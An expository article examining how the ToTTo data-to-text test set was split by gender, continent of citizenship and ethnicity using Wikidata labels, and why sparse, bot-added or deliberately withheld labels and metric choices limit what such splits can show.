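# Demographic subset splits in data-to-text benchmarks and the problem of sparse gender and ethnicity labels

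## Data-to-text generation, its test sets and the labels in Wikidata

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing sentences from structured input such as a table, a record or a list of facts. Researchers have built systems that write weather forecasts, match reports from basketball statistics and restaurant descriptions from a few attributes. Much of the input is information about people, such as an athlete's results, an actor's roles or the outline of a biography. The output then makes claims about a real person that can be wrong. In *ToTTo*, a post on Google's research blog, Parikh and Wang (2021) describe a neural model that turned the Wikipedia infobox of Constant Vanden Stock, a Belgian footballer, into a sentence about an American figure skater.

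One bad sentence about one Belgian doesn't show that a system writes badly about Belgians in general. Researchers have tried to find out whether systems write equally well about different groups of people by using existing test sets. They look up each person's gender, citizenship or ethnicity in Wikidata, the open database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, sort the test examples into groups and compare the scores. Whether a test set divided this way can show a difference in quality between groups, or the absence of one, depends on details of the test set, the scores and the database.

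### A table, some highlighted cells and a sentence

The main example is the dataset that *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A system receives a table from English Wikipedia with certain cells marked, along with the page and section titles, and must write one sentence that describes the marked cells.

The GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) benchmark includes the ToTTo dataset. The sample table on GEM's data card for ToTTo comes from the "Television" section of the page about the American musician "Weird Al" Yankovic. It has four columns, Year, Title, Role and Notes. An annotator has highlighted seven cells, covering one whole row and the year, title and notes of the row below it. The reference, the human-edited sentence against which a metric scores a system's output, states that in 2016 Al appeared in two episodes of *BoJack Horseman* as Captain Peanutbutter and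 landed the lead role in *Milo Murphy's Law*.

No field in this input gives Yankovic's gender, citizenship or ethnicity. The closest indication is the word "Himself" in the Role column, in a cell outside the highlighted rows. Anyone who wants to group examples by these properties has to get them from another source.

Researchers flatten a table into a single string before giving it to a model. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, trained T5, a pretrained language model, on such strings paired with sentences. Parikh and colleagues got their best results from a string that held only the highlighted cells, their headers and the two titles. The titles are very important when the subject is a person, because the name may appear nowhere else. In a sample of 100 sentences, 82 needed the page title. For a table about the 2012 film *Pizza Bagel*, the model's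 output named the right actor, Pillarella, when the input included the titles, but credited the role to someone called Harris when it didn't.

### How annotators made the references

Parikh and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia because asking people to write them from scratch tends to give monotonous text. They used three rules of thumb to pair each sentence with a table that probably described the same thing. The first rule paired a sentence with a table on the same page if they shared a number with at least three non-zero digits. The second required the sentence to match three or more cells in one row of the table. The third applied when a sentence linked to a "List of ..." page whose table linked back to the sentence's own page. Each rule supplied roughly a third of the pairs. The search skipped infoboxes, the summary panels at the top of many articles, because an older dataset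 of biographies, Wikibio, had already used them.

Annotators then cut the Wikipedia sentence down to what the table supports. They highlighted the supporting cells, deleted every phrase without support, replaced unclear subjects with names, and corrected the grammar. In the Yankovic example, they deleted the name of the channel that showed *Milo Murphy's Law* and the fact that Captain Peanutbutter is another character's brother. Across the dataset, the average sentence shrank from 26.6 to 17.4 words and punctuation marks.

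Replacing unclear subjects can remove gender cues, which matters to anyone who later sorts the examples by gender. The original sentence about Gabriele Becker, a German sprinter, called her "she". The annotator replaced the pronoun with her name, so no word in the final reference marks her as a woman. An output with the correct pronoun gains nothing from it when a metric compares the output with this reference, and an output with "he" scores little worse than one with "she" would. Some references keep a pronoun because annotators could make only one replacement per sentence. The reference about the American football player Travis Kelce's last college season, for example, still has "he".

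The finished dataset has 120,761 training examples, 7,700 development examples and 7,700 test examples. Three annotators worked on each development and test example. Their three final sentences all serve as references, and the input uses one randomly chosen annotator's highlighting.

### The overlap and non-overlap halves

ToTTo divides its test set into two halves by whether a table's set of row and column headers also occurs in the training data. To create the division, Parikh and colleagues removed training examples whose header set was rare (five occurrences or fewer) and also appeared in the development or test data. Test examples whose header set still occurs in the remaining training data form the overlap half, and the rest form the non-overlap half. The cut-off of five gave halves of nearly equal size, 3,853 and 3,847. The formula matches whole sets of headers, so a non-overlap table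 may well have a familiar column such as "Year" next to unfamiliar ones.

Non-overlap tables are harder. The best model in the original paper scored 52.7 BLEU (out of 100) on the overlap half and 35.1 on the non-overlap half. The largest T5 model of Kale and Rastogi scored 41.4 on the non-overlap half and 49.5 on the whole test set.

GEM's data card swaps the overlap and non-overlap halves. It describes the overlap examples as harder because they share no headers with the training data, but the definition in the original paper and the scores both contradict this. The mix-up matters because the gap in scores between the halves is large, and a group of people whose tables fall more often in the non-overlap half would score lower for that reason alone.

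### How BLEU and BLEURT score an output

BLEU counts shared runs of words. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues defined it for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002), one takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the outputs and works out what fraction also occurs in the references. Repetition earns nothing extra. An output that consists of "the" seven times has only two matches if no reference contains more than two. The four fractions, p₁ to p₄, go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the result if the outputs are too short:

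BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the total length of the outputs, and r is the total length of the references, counting for each output only the reference closest to it in length. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

This metric can score a false sentence higher than a true one. If the only reference is "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay", an output that only changes 1995 to 1996 scores 78, although it is false. The true output "At the 1995 World Championships Gabriele Becker ran in the individual event and the relay" scores 34.

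Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU scores on single sentences often differ from human judgment, so they intended BLEU for whole test sets and pooled the counts over all sentences before computing the fractions. They argued that chance differences in wording would then cancel out, because every system is scored against the same references. This argument applies to comparing two systems on the same sentences, but comparing one system's scores for two groups of people involves different sentences and references, so the chance differences may not cancel out.

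In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) replaced the counting with a trained model. They started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it on about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia sentences, each paired with its original. To make the alterations, they blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, or dropped words. They then trained the model further on human ratings of real outputs, a few thousand of them in the smallest case. BLEURT takes an output and its reference and estimates the rating a person would give. On translations into English from 2017, its scores for individual sentences had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for a sentence-level version of BLEU.

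BLEURT is better than BLEU at recognising a correct paraphrase, though as a trained model it may have biases of its own. Its scores can be negative and have no fixed maximum. In GEM's first baseline results, a small T5 model scored 42.2 BLEU and 0.179 BLEURT on ToTTo's development examples. Both metrics remain in use. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses them alongside ratings by large language models.

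### What a single average leaves out

If a system scores 20 points lower on 100 of the 7,700 test examples than on the rest, its average over the whole test set drops by only about a quarter of a point, which would be easy to miss on a leaderboard.

Dividing a test set can show where a system performs badly. WebNLG is a dataset whose inputs are lists of facts, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, and part of its test set covers topics absent from the training data. Kale and Rastogi had people judge 500 examples, half from familiar topics and half from new ones. On familiar topics, the raters found 92% of T5's sentences accurate, compared with 89% for DualEnc, the strongest earlier system. On new topics, the figures were 90% for T5 and 66% for DualEnc. An average over both halves would have shown that DualEnc was less accurate, but not that most of the gap came from the new topics.

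Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021) warned in *The GEM Benchmark* that a benchmark can reduce progress to one number and encourage people to raise that number without regard to fairness. They added special test sets to GEM, some with altered inputs and others drawn as subsets from the existing test data. For ToTTo, the subsets include groups by gender, continent of citizenship and ethnicity, based on labels from Wikidata.

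### Wikidata's items, statements and three properties

Wikidata went online in October 2012. Its basic unit is the item, a page for one person, place, work or concept, whose identifier begins with Q. Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a teaching glossary, uses the example of the writer Douglas Adams, Q42. Editors record facts about an item as statements. A statement pairs a property, whose identifier begins with P, with a value. For example, a statement on a Kenyan runner's item might pair "country of citizenship" with "Kenya". Editors can add a source to a statement, or a qualifier that gives more detail.

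Wikidata editors can rank statements as preferred, normal or deprecated. *WiDiff* (2026) explains that these ranks let Wikidata keep outdated facts alongside current ones. A person who changed citizenship can have two citizenship statements, and a program that reads both will count that person under both countries.

*Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, separates Wikidata's machine-readable content from the short texts meant for human readers. This distinction affects demographic splits because a program that searches only the statements will find no citizenship for an item described as "American singer" if no editor has added a citizenship statement.

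Three properties supply the demographic labels:

| Property | Identifier | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | P21 | One field for both |
| Country of citizenship | P27 | The state or states of which the person is or was a citizen |
| Ethnic group | P172 | The person's ethnicity, under a strict rule of evidence |

Wikidata editors never fully agreed on what P21 means. According to Cambridge's Moore Library, its English label changed from "gender" to "sex" and back on its first day, 4 February 2013, and did not settle on "sex or gender" until January 2014. In *The P21 Problem*, a student project at the University of Washington, Rodriguez objects that the field conflates sex with gender identity and that editors have no agreed guidelines for it. The value "female" on an item therefore does not show whether the editor meant sex or gender identity.

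Citizenship is a legal tie to a state and a poor stand-in for ancestry. Grouping people by citizenship (P27) places a Kenyan-born runner who now competes for Denmark with the Danes if Danish citizenship is the only one on record.

P172 has the strictest conditions. Its description, which CityGraph's *ethnic group (P172)* reproduces, requires a "VERY high standard of proof". Editors should fill in the field only if the person claims the ethnicity, if scholars widely agree on it, or if the person is fictional and the work portrays them that way. Editors who follow this rule will often leave the field empty, and an empty field tells us nothing about the person's ethnicity.

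Linking a ToTTo table to these labels is simple in principle. Each example includes the address of the Wikipedia page that holds the table, and that page links to its Wikidata item. Readers can find the link under "Tools" in the side panel, as Wikipedia's page on Wikidata explains, and a program can look up the items for thousands of pages. For a table on Yankovic's page, any values for P21, P27 and P172 in the linked item determine which groups the example joins.

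The lookup works only if the page is about the person the sentence describes. Of the pairs that Parikh and colleagues sent to annotators, 34.7% came from the rule about "List of ..." pages. Looking up one of these pages should return the Wikidata item for the list, which has no gender or citizenship, even when the sentence describes a person on the list. GEM's demographic splits use only test examples from pages about people.

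## Splitting the ToTTo test set by gender, continent and ethnicity

Two papers from 2021 describe the demographic splits of ToTTo. Gehrmann and colleagues set out the groups when they announced GEM in February. They gave no scores for them because GEM had not yet released its test sets and the first baseline results came from validation data. A few months later, Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, ran four models on the test set and scored each group. All eight had also worked on the GEM paper, so their study continues the same project and is not an independent check.

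Mille and colleagues built 80 challenge sets, which are test sets for specific aspects of a model's behaviour. Some contain typing errors in the input, and others consist of Covid-19 news that the models had not seen in training. Only three of the 80 concern demographic groups, and all three split the ToTTo test set.

### Selecting pages and looking up people

The procedure starts with the 7,700 test examples and keeps those whose table comes from a Wikipedia page about a person. According to GEM's data card, most ToTTo tables do not focus on people, so this step probably removes more than half of the test set. The descriptions of the splits do not give the total number of examples that remain, so readers cannot calculate from the published counts what share of the people have a recorded ethnicity.

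The next step is to look the person up in Wikidata. One example in Parikh and colleagues' paper is a table from the page of an American football player named Craig, with his rushing and receiving yards for each season. The reference summarizes his career as eleven NFL seasons, 8,189 rushing yards and 566 receptions. If this example were in the test set and Craig's Wikidata item recorded "male" and "United States of America", its score would count toward the averages for men, North America and US citizens. It would count toward the African American average only if an editor had also filled in an ethnic group.

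The labels describe the subject of the page, even if the sentence also mentions other people. A sentence from an actress's page about her and a male co-star counts as an example about a woman.

The counts from this lookup decided which groups the researchers could compare:

| Property | What the test set contains | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Seven people with a value other than male or female | Men, women |
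| Nationality | 19 countries with more than ten people each, one of them (Kenya) in Africa | Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania, South America |
| Ethnicity | About 150 examples with a label, 128 of them African American; fewer than five Yoruba and fewer than five Punjabi | African Americans, US citizens |

### Seven people outside the two gender groups

Gehrmann and colleagues left these seven people out of the gender comparison because one unusual table can substantially change an average over so few. Examples about these people still count towards the overall score, but a model could misgender all seven without affecting the gender comparison.

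The sources describe the seven people differently. Gehrmann and colleagues say they have "a different gender" from male and female, while GEM's data card and an appendix to the preprint by Mille and colleagues call them non-binary. These descriptions are not equivalent, because Wikidata's "sex or gender" field also accepts values such as "trans woman", which is a separate entry from "female" but does not mean the person is non-binary. If the program searched only for "male" and "female", the women's group would leave out trans women whose items carry the more specific value. None of the sources lists the seven values, so a reader can't tell whether the seven include trans women.

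The descriptions also omit the sizes of the two groups that the researchers did compare. Gehrmann and colleagues mention a general limit of about 500 examples per challenge set, adopted to save computing time, but Mille and colleagues mention that limit only for test sets with altered inputs, which require a model to produce new outputs. At least some of the other ToTTo subsets are far larger, such as the 2,221 test examples with exactly three highlighted cells listed in the data card.

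### Kenya and the continents

Wikidata records citizenship by country, and a comparison by country would have been more informative than one by continent, but the test set has too few people per country. Only 19 countries have more than ten people, and a group of eleven or twelve is hardly more useful than the group of seven left out of the gender split. Gehrmann and colleagues pooled the countries into six continents so that people from small groups would still be included in the comparison.

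Pooling countries by continent can hide differences between them, most clearly in Africa, where every country except Kenya contributes at most ten people. If a model wrote well about Kenyans and badly about Nigerians, the published Africa average would hide the difference. The North America group combines the United States with Mexico, Canada and the Caribbean, but Americans probably make up most of it, so its average may mainly reflect how well a model writes about them.

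People can also have citizenships on more than one continent. Gehrmann and colleagues write that in this case they "may include the person in any of the included continents". This could mean that a footballer with Brazilian and Italian citizenship goes into one of the two groups, chosen in some unstated way, or into both. If the footballer goes into only one, another team following the same description could produce different groups. If the footballer goes into both, the same example affects both groups' averages.

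### The 128 African American examples

Ethnicity is by far the rarest of the three labels. Gehrmann and colleagues found it for fewer than 150 test examples, about 2% of the test set, while the data card gives the figure as 150. This scarcity is consistent with Wikidata's strict standard of proof for the field. African Americans account for 128 of the examples, which leaves only about 20 for all other ethnicities combined. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore could not compare results for groups such as Yoruba and Punjabi people.

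The only possible comparison was therefore between African Americans and US citizens in general, because Wikidata mostly lacks the labels needed for a comparison with white Americans or Asian Americans. The group of US citizens also includes African Americans, both labelled and unlabelled, which makes differences between the two groups harder to see.

Only 21 of the 128 African Americans are women, so the group's result mostly reflects performance on men. Neither paper gives a separate score for African American women, which would be based on just 21 examples.

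Gehrmann and colleagues also switch between examples and people, first counting 128 "test examples" and then referring to "the 128 people". If one person's page supplied several tables, such as lists of a singer's albums and awards, the 128 examples would describe fewer than 128 people. Two tables from the same page tend to share a topic and a layout, so they provide less information than tables about two different people would.

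### Matching the comparison subsets

Groups of people can differ in ways that are unrelated to gender or ethnicity but still affect scores. One such difference is the share of examples from the overlap and non-overlap halves of the test set, which Gehrmann and colleagues controlled for in all three splits. Models score much higher on the overlap tables, whose headers also occur in the training data.

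A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 60% of the tables about women but only 40% of the tables about men came from the non-overlap half, and the model performed equally well on both groups within each half. The best model in the original ToTTo paper scored 35.1 BLEU on non-overlap tables and 52.7 on overlap tables. If we treat BLEU as a simple average, which is roughly right here, the women's group would score about 0.6 × 35.1 + 0.4 × 52.7 = 42.1, and the men's about 0.4 × 35.1 + 0.6 × 52.7 = 45.7. This gap of about 3.5 points would come entirely from the different shares of overlap tables, so giving both groups the same share would remove it.

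The researchers can only match groups by dropping examples, since the test set is fixed. To evenly split a group with 600 overlap and 400 non-overlap examples, they would have to drop 200 overlap examples. The GEM paper does not explain how they chose which examples to keep.

For the ethnicity split, Gehrmann and colleagues also built a comparison subset that "matches these counts", meaning the 21 women among 128 people. They probably drew 128 examples about US citizens, 21 of them about women. Tables about men and women may get different scores, so without the matching, a difference in the share of women could show up as a difference between ethnic groups.

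The later descriptions do not mention this step. In the data card and the preprint's appendix, the comparison group is a subset "that includes all US citizens", and the results chart has the label "all_usa". It is unclear whether Mille and colleagues kept the matched subset and described it loosely, or replaced it with every US citizen in the test set.

The uncertainty affects how to read their result. They found higher scores for tables about men, and men make up five sixths of the African American group. If the comparison group was all US citizens and had a larger share of women, its average would be lower for that reason alone. This would make the African American group look better than it should and the reported gap smaller than the true one. If the share of women among US citizens in the test set was smaller instead, the reported gap would be too large.

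### How Mille and colleagues trained and scored the models

Mille and colleagues used four sizes of mT5, a version of T5 trained on text in about 100 languages. The sizes were small (300 million parameters), base (600 million), large (1.3 billion) and XL (3.7 billion). They trained each model further on ToTTo's training examples for 10,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEU score on the validation set.

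Each model then wrote one sentence per test table. The same outputs can be used to score each demographic group, because every group is a subset of the test set. BLEURT rates each output separately, so the evaluation software can store the 7,700 ratings and average them by group. BLEU pools word counts over many sentences and must be recomputed for each group.

This makes it easy to produce many scores. Across all the datasets, Mille and colleagues computed 56 metrics on 940 sets and subsets, which gave 52,640 scores for each model. They could discuss only a small selection in the paper, and chose to show BLEURT for the demographic groups in ToTTo.

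### Higher scores for men, lower scores for African Americans

Mille and colleagues write that the models "consistently perform better" on tables about men than on tables about women. Scores were lower on tables about African Americans than on tables about US citizens overall, and varied widely between continents. Mille and colleagues do not name the continents with the highest and lowest scores in the text.

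The paper charts these results without printing the values. The BLEURT axis has labels at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so readers can see which group scored higher but can't measure the gap precisely.

Even exact values would be hard to interpret. Mille and colleagues point out that BLEURT scores vary so much between datasets that it is unclear what a given change means. In their results for WebNLG, a dataset of short lists of facts, the base model's BLEURT score fell from −0.10 on inputs with five facts to −0.14 on inputs with seven, while its BLEU score rose from 41.2 to 43.2. The longer inputs therefore appear harder by BLEURT but easier by BLEU. A gap between men and women on BLEURT might likewise shrink or change direction on another metric, but the paper reports only BLEURT for the demographic groups.

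The agreement between the four models shows that the gaps were not specific to one model size, and that making the model twelve times larger didn't remove them. It can't show that the same gaps would appear with a different set of tables about men and women or about African Americans, because all four models learned from the same training examples, wrote about the same people and were scored against the same references. If the 128 African American examples happened to include some unusually difficult tables, all four models would score lower on them.

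Mille and colleagues report no significance test for the demographic groups. Such a test would estimate how easily chance in the selection of examples could produce these gaps. Elsewhere in the paper, they call differences that look large "significant" without giving a test. The error bars in their WebNLG chart show variation between model sizes, not the uncertainty that comes from having few examples.

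In ToTTo as a whole, neither table size nor the number of highlighted cells affected scores. So even if tables about women tended to be larger or to have more highlighted cells, that alone would probably not explain their lower scores. In WebNLG, by contrast, the base model's BLEURT score fell steadily from 0.20 for inputs with one fact to −0.14 for inputs with seven.

### The limits that the researchers state

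Mille and colleagues introduce the demographic gaps as "unexpected proxies for performance". A proxy here is a property that correlates with scores, whether or not it causes them. They ask readers to interpret the comparisons with caution because their approach "leaves room for different confounding factors in the distribution of the inputs", meaning properties that differ between groups and also affect scores. The topic of the table is an obvious candidate, since men and women in Wikipedia may be known for different sports or professions, and matching on overlap does not control for topic.

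Their tests with altered inputs avoid this weakness because they compare each example with itself. To measure the effect of typing errors, they scored the outputs for about 500 examples, added errors to the same inputs and scored the new outputs. They could therefore treat the change in score as an effect of the errors. The demographic splits instead compare tables about different groups of people, and the researchers can balance them only as far as the existing test set allows. They acknowledge that some groups will always be too small to include.

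In the published paper, Mille and colleagues also discuss whether their results reflect flaws in the models or the metrics. They say that their work doesn't clearly answer this, but they lean towards the models, on the grounds that researchers have examined the metrics more extensively. That argument is weak for demographic gaps, because a metric can agree well with human ratings over a whole test set and still underrate correct sentences about one group, and general validation would not reveal this bias.

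They add that their test sets do not replace studies with human subjects, and that anyone who links a model's performance to protected attributes such as ethnicity should thoroughly document the reasons. They also recommend consulting the communities concerned. The published paper refers readers to an appendix for the motivation behind the ToTTo splits, but the PDF ends with the references. The explanation is in the preprint and, in nearly the same words, on GEM's data card.

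### Who can repeat the audit

Anyone can download the ToTTo test tables, but the team behind the dataset keeps the reference sentences private. The code that loads GEM's datasets from Hugging Face, as shown in the change *Fix URL in gem dataset for totto config*, returns an empty list in place of the references for each test example. Keeping the references private stops people from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from computing BLEU or BLEURT for a group of their choice.

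Researchers can send their model's outputs to the ToTTo leaderboard, which returns scores for the whole test set, the overlap half and the non-overlap half, but not the average for women or for Kenyans. Mille and colleagues were better placed to get these averages because two of them, Kale and Gehrmann, worked at Google Research, which created ToTTo, and Gehrmann was also one of the dataset's authors.

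One workaround for an outside team is to build the same groups from the development set, which also has 7,700 examples and comes with public references. The ethnic groups would probably be about as small as in the test set. Developers also use the development set to choose between versions of a model, as Mille and colleagues did, so it is not fully held out. Because its references have been public since 2020, a newer language model may have seen them during training.

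The team could also have people compare the outputs with the tables instead of using references. In the original ToTTo evaluation, raters checked whether the input supported each statement in the output and how many of the highlighted cells the output covered. Such checks would catch errors that a comparison with the reference can miss, but they cost far more than running BLEURT.

GEM has collected outputs and automatic scores for more than 20 models. According to Mille and colleagues, these include their mT5 models, the standard T5, and ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads text byte by byte. Without running any model, a researcher could sort these outputs by the gender or citizenship of the person described and have raters judge them.

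The groups themselves are harder to reproduce. Volunteers edit Wikidata continually, so looking up the same pages again would add people whose ethnicity was missing in 2021 and might drop others whose statements editors have since removed. Repeating the exact comparison would require the original groups, which is a reason to publish the list of examples in each group along with the scores.

### Later work on ToTTo

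GEM released a second version of its benchmark in June 2022, with 40 datasets, still including ToTTo, and an online service for evaluating models. Gehrmann transferred ToTTo's data card to the new version, and the card still describes the demographic splits with the counts from 2021. For previous results, it refers readers to the leaderboard, which has no demographic scores. GEM last updated its copy of the dataset in October 2022.

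No published study appears to have rerun the three splits on newer models, though researchers have kept using ToTTo for other purposes. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024), for example, used it to test how well open-source language models could tell which parts of a table to describe, a question that doesn't require any information about the people in the tables.

The closest follow-up in spirit, *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022), used other data. It presents a system that searches the web for information about a person and writes a whole biography, section by section. To test how the system performs when the web has less information, Fan and Gardent compared its biographies of women with its biographies in general. Instead of relying on the women in an existing test set, they assembled a new dataset of 1,500 biographies of women,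 nearly twelve times the number of African American examples in ToTTo.

The scores reported by Mille and colleagues come from four mT5 models from 2021. Those models learned to describe tables from ToTTo's training examples, so any imbalance between men and women in those examples could have affected their output. A current model prompted with instructions and a few sample tables doesn't learn the task this way. Its score gaps could be smaller, larger or reversed, and the 2021 scores give little basis for predicting which.

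## How much Wikidata records about gender, citizenship and ethnicity

Gehrmann and colleagues found an ethnicity for only about 150 of ToTTo's 7,700 test examples, and the same label is missing for nearly everyone in Wikidata. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, measured how much is missing. On 6 August 2026, Kronk used QLever, a fast search engine for databases of this kind, to download the recorded facts about 6,505,428 people. The label coverage, meaning the share of people who have a given label, differs enormously between properties:

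| Property | People with a label | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 5,222,308 | 80.28% |
| Country of citizenship | 2,489,203 | 38.26% |
| Ethnic group | 78,065 | 1.20% |
| Sexual orientation | 15,240 | 0.23% |

These averages combine very different kinds of people. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) covers 4,325 politicians, and Wikidata records gender for all but one of them and citizenship for 99.6%. Ethnic group is not among the properties recorded for more than half of the politicians, so at least half of even this well-documented group lack it.

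### An incomplete download

Kronk's total is too low. In UMBC's *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, a set of university course slides from 2022, a similar search returned 10,298,074 people. In *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, Metilli and Paolini counted about 1.8 million women and 5.7 million men in April 2022, together a million more than Kronk's total for everyone. They also found 1,956 trans men, trans women and non-binary people, whereas Kronk's 0.02% for these groups comes to about 1,000. Wikidata has grown since 2022, so the download probably left out more than a third of the people, a discrepancy Kronk doesn't discuss.

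The percentages could still be right if the people in the download resemble those it left out. This seems to be the case for ethnicity. *I have always found the whole area a minefield* (Baker and Mahal, 2024) reports just under 110,000 items with an ethnic group. Dividing that by UMBC's total gives 1.1%, very close to Kronk's 1.2%. For gender, dividing Metilli and Paolini's counts by the same total gives about 73%, somewhat below Kronk's 80%.

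The citizenship figure is the least certain. According to Wikipedia's *Equity lists/Nationality*, editors have used the citizenship property 4.8 million times, nearly twice Kronk's number of people with a citizenship. Kronk's figures also show more than two citizenship statements per person (5,178,210 for 2,489,203 people), although most people have only one citizenship. The download may have dropped people, or the program may have counted some statements more than once. True coverage could be closer to half than to 38%.

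Kronk gives a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points for the share of women. This margin covers only chance variation, which is tiny with five million people, not errors from an incomplete download or missing labels. Kronk has published the code, and the analysis takes about eight minutes on one computer, so someone could settle the question by repeating it with a complete download.

### Where the gender labels come from

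Among people with a recorded gender, Kronk found 71.27% men, 28.71% women and 0.02% with a nonbinary or trans value. The share of women was lower in earlier counts: 16% in April 2016, according to the numbers in the blog post *Wikidata its sex ratio II* (2016), 22% in *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021), and 24% in Metilli and Paolini's counts for 2022. Women's share has probably risen, although the incomplete download may account for part of the latest increase.

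Gender coverage has fallen since April 2016, when only 7% of the 3.1 million people in Wikidata had no male or female label. Editors and bots have since added people faster than they have added gender labels.

Bots supplied millions of the gender labels. Metilli and Paolini trace this to February 2013, when Wikidata's editors approved a bot that copied gender from Wikipedia categories such as "Women physicists". Later bots used library databases, first names, or the most frequent pronoun in a person's article. Baker and Mahal describe two bots that worked in sequence in 2021. If an item had the name "James M. Smith", one bot added the given name "James", and the other then added "male" because James is a male name. Neither bot had any information about the person beyond the name. A wrong guess puts a person in the wrong group when researchers split a test set by gender, and nobody has measured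 how many such errors remain.

The editors' early dispute over whether the field should record sex or gender centered on what they could know about a person. One editor, Kaldari, wanted the field to record the gender a person is publicly known as, because editors rarely know anything about a person's body. Others replied that sex is easier to establish for historical figures, since a king of France, for example, had to be male. Baker and Mahal argue that people who use the data today see a simple binary without the doubts behind it. *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025) cites another study, by Weathington and Brubaker, which found similar friction over how to record queer identities.

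Metilli and Paolini found 31 permitted values for gender in use on Wikidata in December 2021, arranged in a classification that matched no published model of gender they knew of. Between 2014 and 2016, this classification didn't treat "transgender female" as a kind of "female", so a search for all women left out trans women recorded under that value. Editors restored the link in 2016, several years before the ToTTo splits.

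### Why editors leave ethnicity blank

Bots can't fill in ethnicity as freely, because Wikidata's page for the property still had a strict rule about evidence in August 2026. The page lists "race", "culture", "tribal affiliation" and "(cultural) nationality" as other names for the property, so two editors who both follow the rule may record different kinds of fact.

Wikidata requires a reference for ethnic group statements, and bots delete statements that lack one. Baker and Mahal report that these deletions happen in regular sweeps, and that between sweeps roughly half of the items with an ethnic group lack the required reference. The number of labels a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how recently a bot has run.

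Privacy is another reason for restraint. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Resolution* on biographies of living people calls on editors to respect "human dignity" and personal privacy when they add or remove information. According to Wikidata's *Help:Deprecation*, the policy on living people applies to all statements, and editors can't keep private information that has no public source just by marking it as deprecated. Lindsey describes the same concern in a pilot project in which more than seventy galleries, libraries, archives and museums added data about people connected with their collections. Recording someone's race, ethnicity or gender identity in an open database may go against that person's wishes.

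A blank field can thus be deliberate. Baker and Mahal left ethnicity out of their own database of women who worked in archaeology, history and heritage in Britain because they consider ethnic categories too unstable across times and places to record as simple facts. They concede that this can hide the presence of Black British people and lead users to assume that everyone in the data is white.

Their example of a missing label is the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who was born in Jamaica and spent his adult life in Britain. The *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* describes him as "of mixed African, Scottish, and Portuguese descent". His Wikidata item lists citizenship of Jamaica and the United Kingdom but no ethnicity. A table about Hall in the ToTTo test set would therefore not count towards any ethnic group.

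Citizenship can't fill this gap, and editors don't always use the property to record legal citizenship. Baker and Mahal found that it began as "nationality" in 2013 and that many statements still record something closer to nationality. One editor noted that Dante lived long before there was an Italian state, but thought the property should still apply to him because most people find it obvious that he was Italian.

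### Whether majority groups go unlabelled

Wikidata editors and the biographies they rely on may mention ethnicity mainly when a person belongs to a minority. A Black American senator's item would then have an ethnicity label, while a white senator's would not. Baker and Mahal call this unmarked whiteness. They give examples of it but don't measure it.

Kronk found that 75.5% of people with a sexual orientation recorded in Wikidata are not heterosexual, compared with about 12% in the international Ipsos surveys used as a baseline. If the people in Wikidata resembled those in the surveys, a non-heterosexual person would be more than 20 times as likely as a heterosexual person to have their orientation recorded.

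The ethnicity figures show the same pattern for Americans. The most common labels in Kronk's data are African American (22.4% of people with a stated ethnicity), Han Chinese (18.2%), Ashkenazi Jewish (14.1%) and Euro-American (12.8%). About 17,500 people are labelled African American and 10,000 Euro-American, although white Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one. Han Chinese is an exception to the pattern, because the label is common even though Han Chinese people are the large majority in China. A bulk import from another database could explain this, but Kronk didn't trace where the labels came from.

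An earlier measurement gives a broader view. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, took the 50 most common ethnicities, which covered about 90% of the results, and sorted them by hand into seven races. They did the same for scientists, software developers and engineers. Separately, they sorted the 50 most common countries of citizenship into continents. The last row of this table adds their figures for Europe and North America together:

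| Share of labelled people (%) | Everyone | Scientists | Software developers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.63 | 83.95 | 44.08 | 70.74 |
| Black | 18.60 | 9.05 | 16.95 | 14.72 |
| Asian | 39.35 | 1.10 | 20.34 | 5.97 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.37 | 5.46 | 15.25 | 6.75 |
| Indigenous to America, Hispanic/Latino or Pacific Islander | 2.15 | 0.44 | 3.38 | 1.76 |
| European or North American citizenship | 73.57 | 86.49 | 87.97 | 86.33 |

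Shaik and colleagues conclude that Wikidata overrepresents white people, who make up 17.8% of the world population by their estimate. The last row suggests that editors also record ethnicity less often for white people than for others, which can be true even if white people are overrepresented. Almost three quarters of the people with a recorded citizenship are European or North American, but only 38% of those with a recorded ethnicity are white. If editors recorded ethnicity equally often for everyone, only about half of these Europeans and North Americans would be white, which is hard to believe.

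The pattern is absent for scientists, whose white share (84%) nearly equals their share of European and North American citizens (86%). The hand-made grouping of ethnicities into races may be the reason. If Shaik and colleagues put Ashkenazi Jews under "White", some of the scientists labelled white belong to a minority whose ethnicity biographies often mention. The paper doesn't list which ethnicities went into each race, so readers can't check this. For software developers, the percentages fit a total of just 59 people, too few to support any conclusion.

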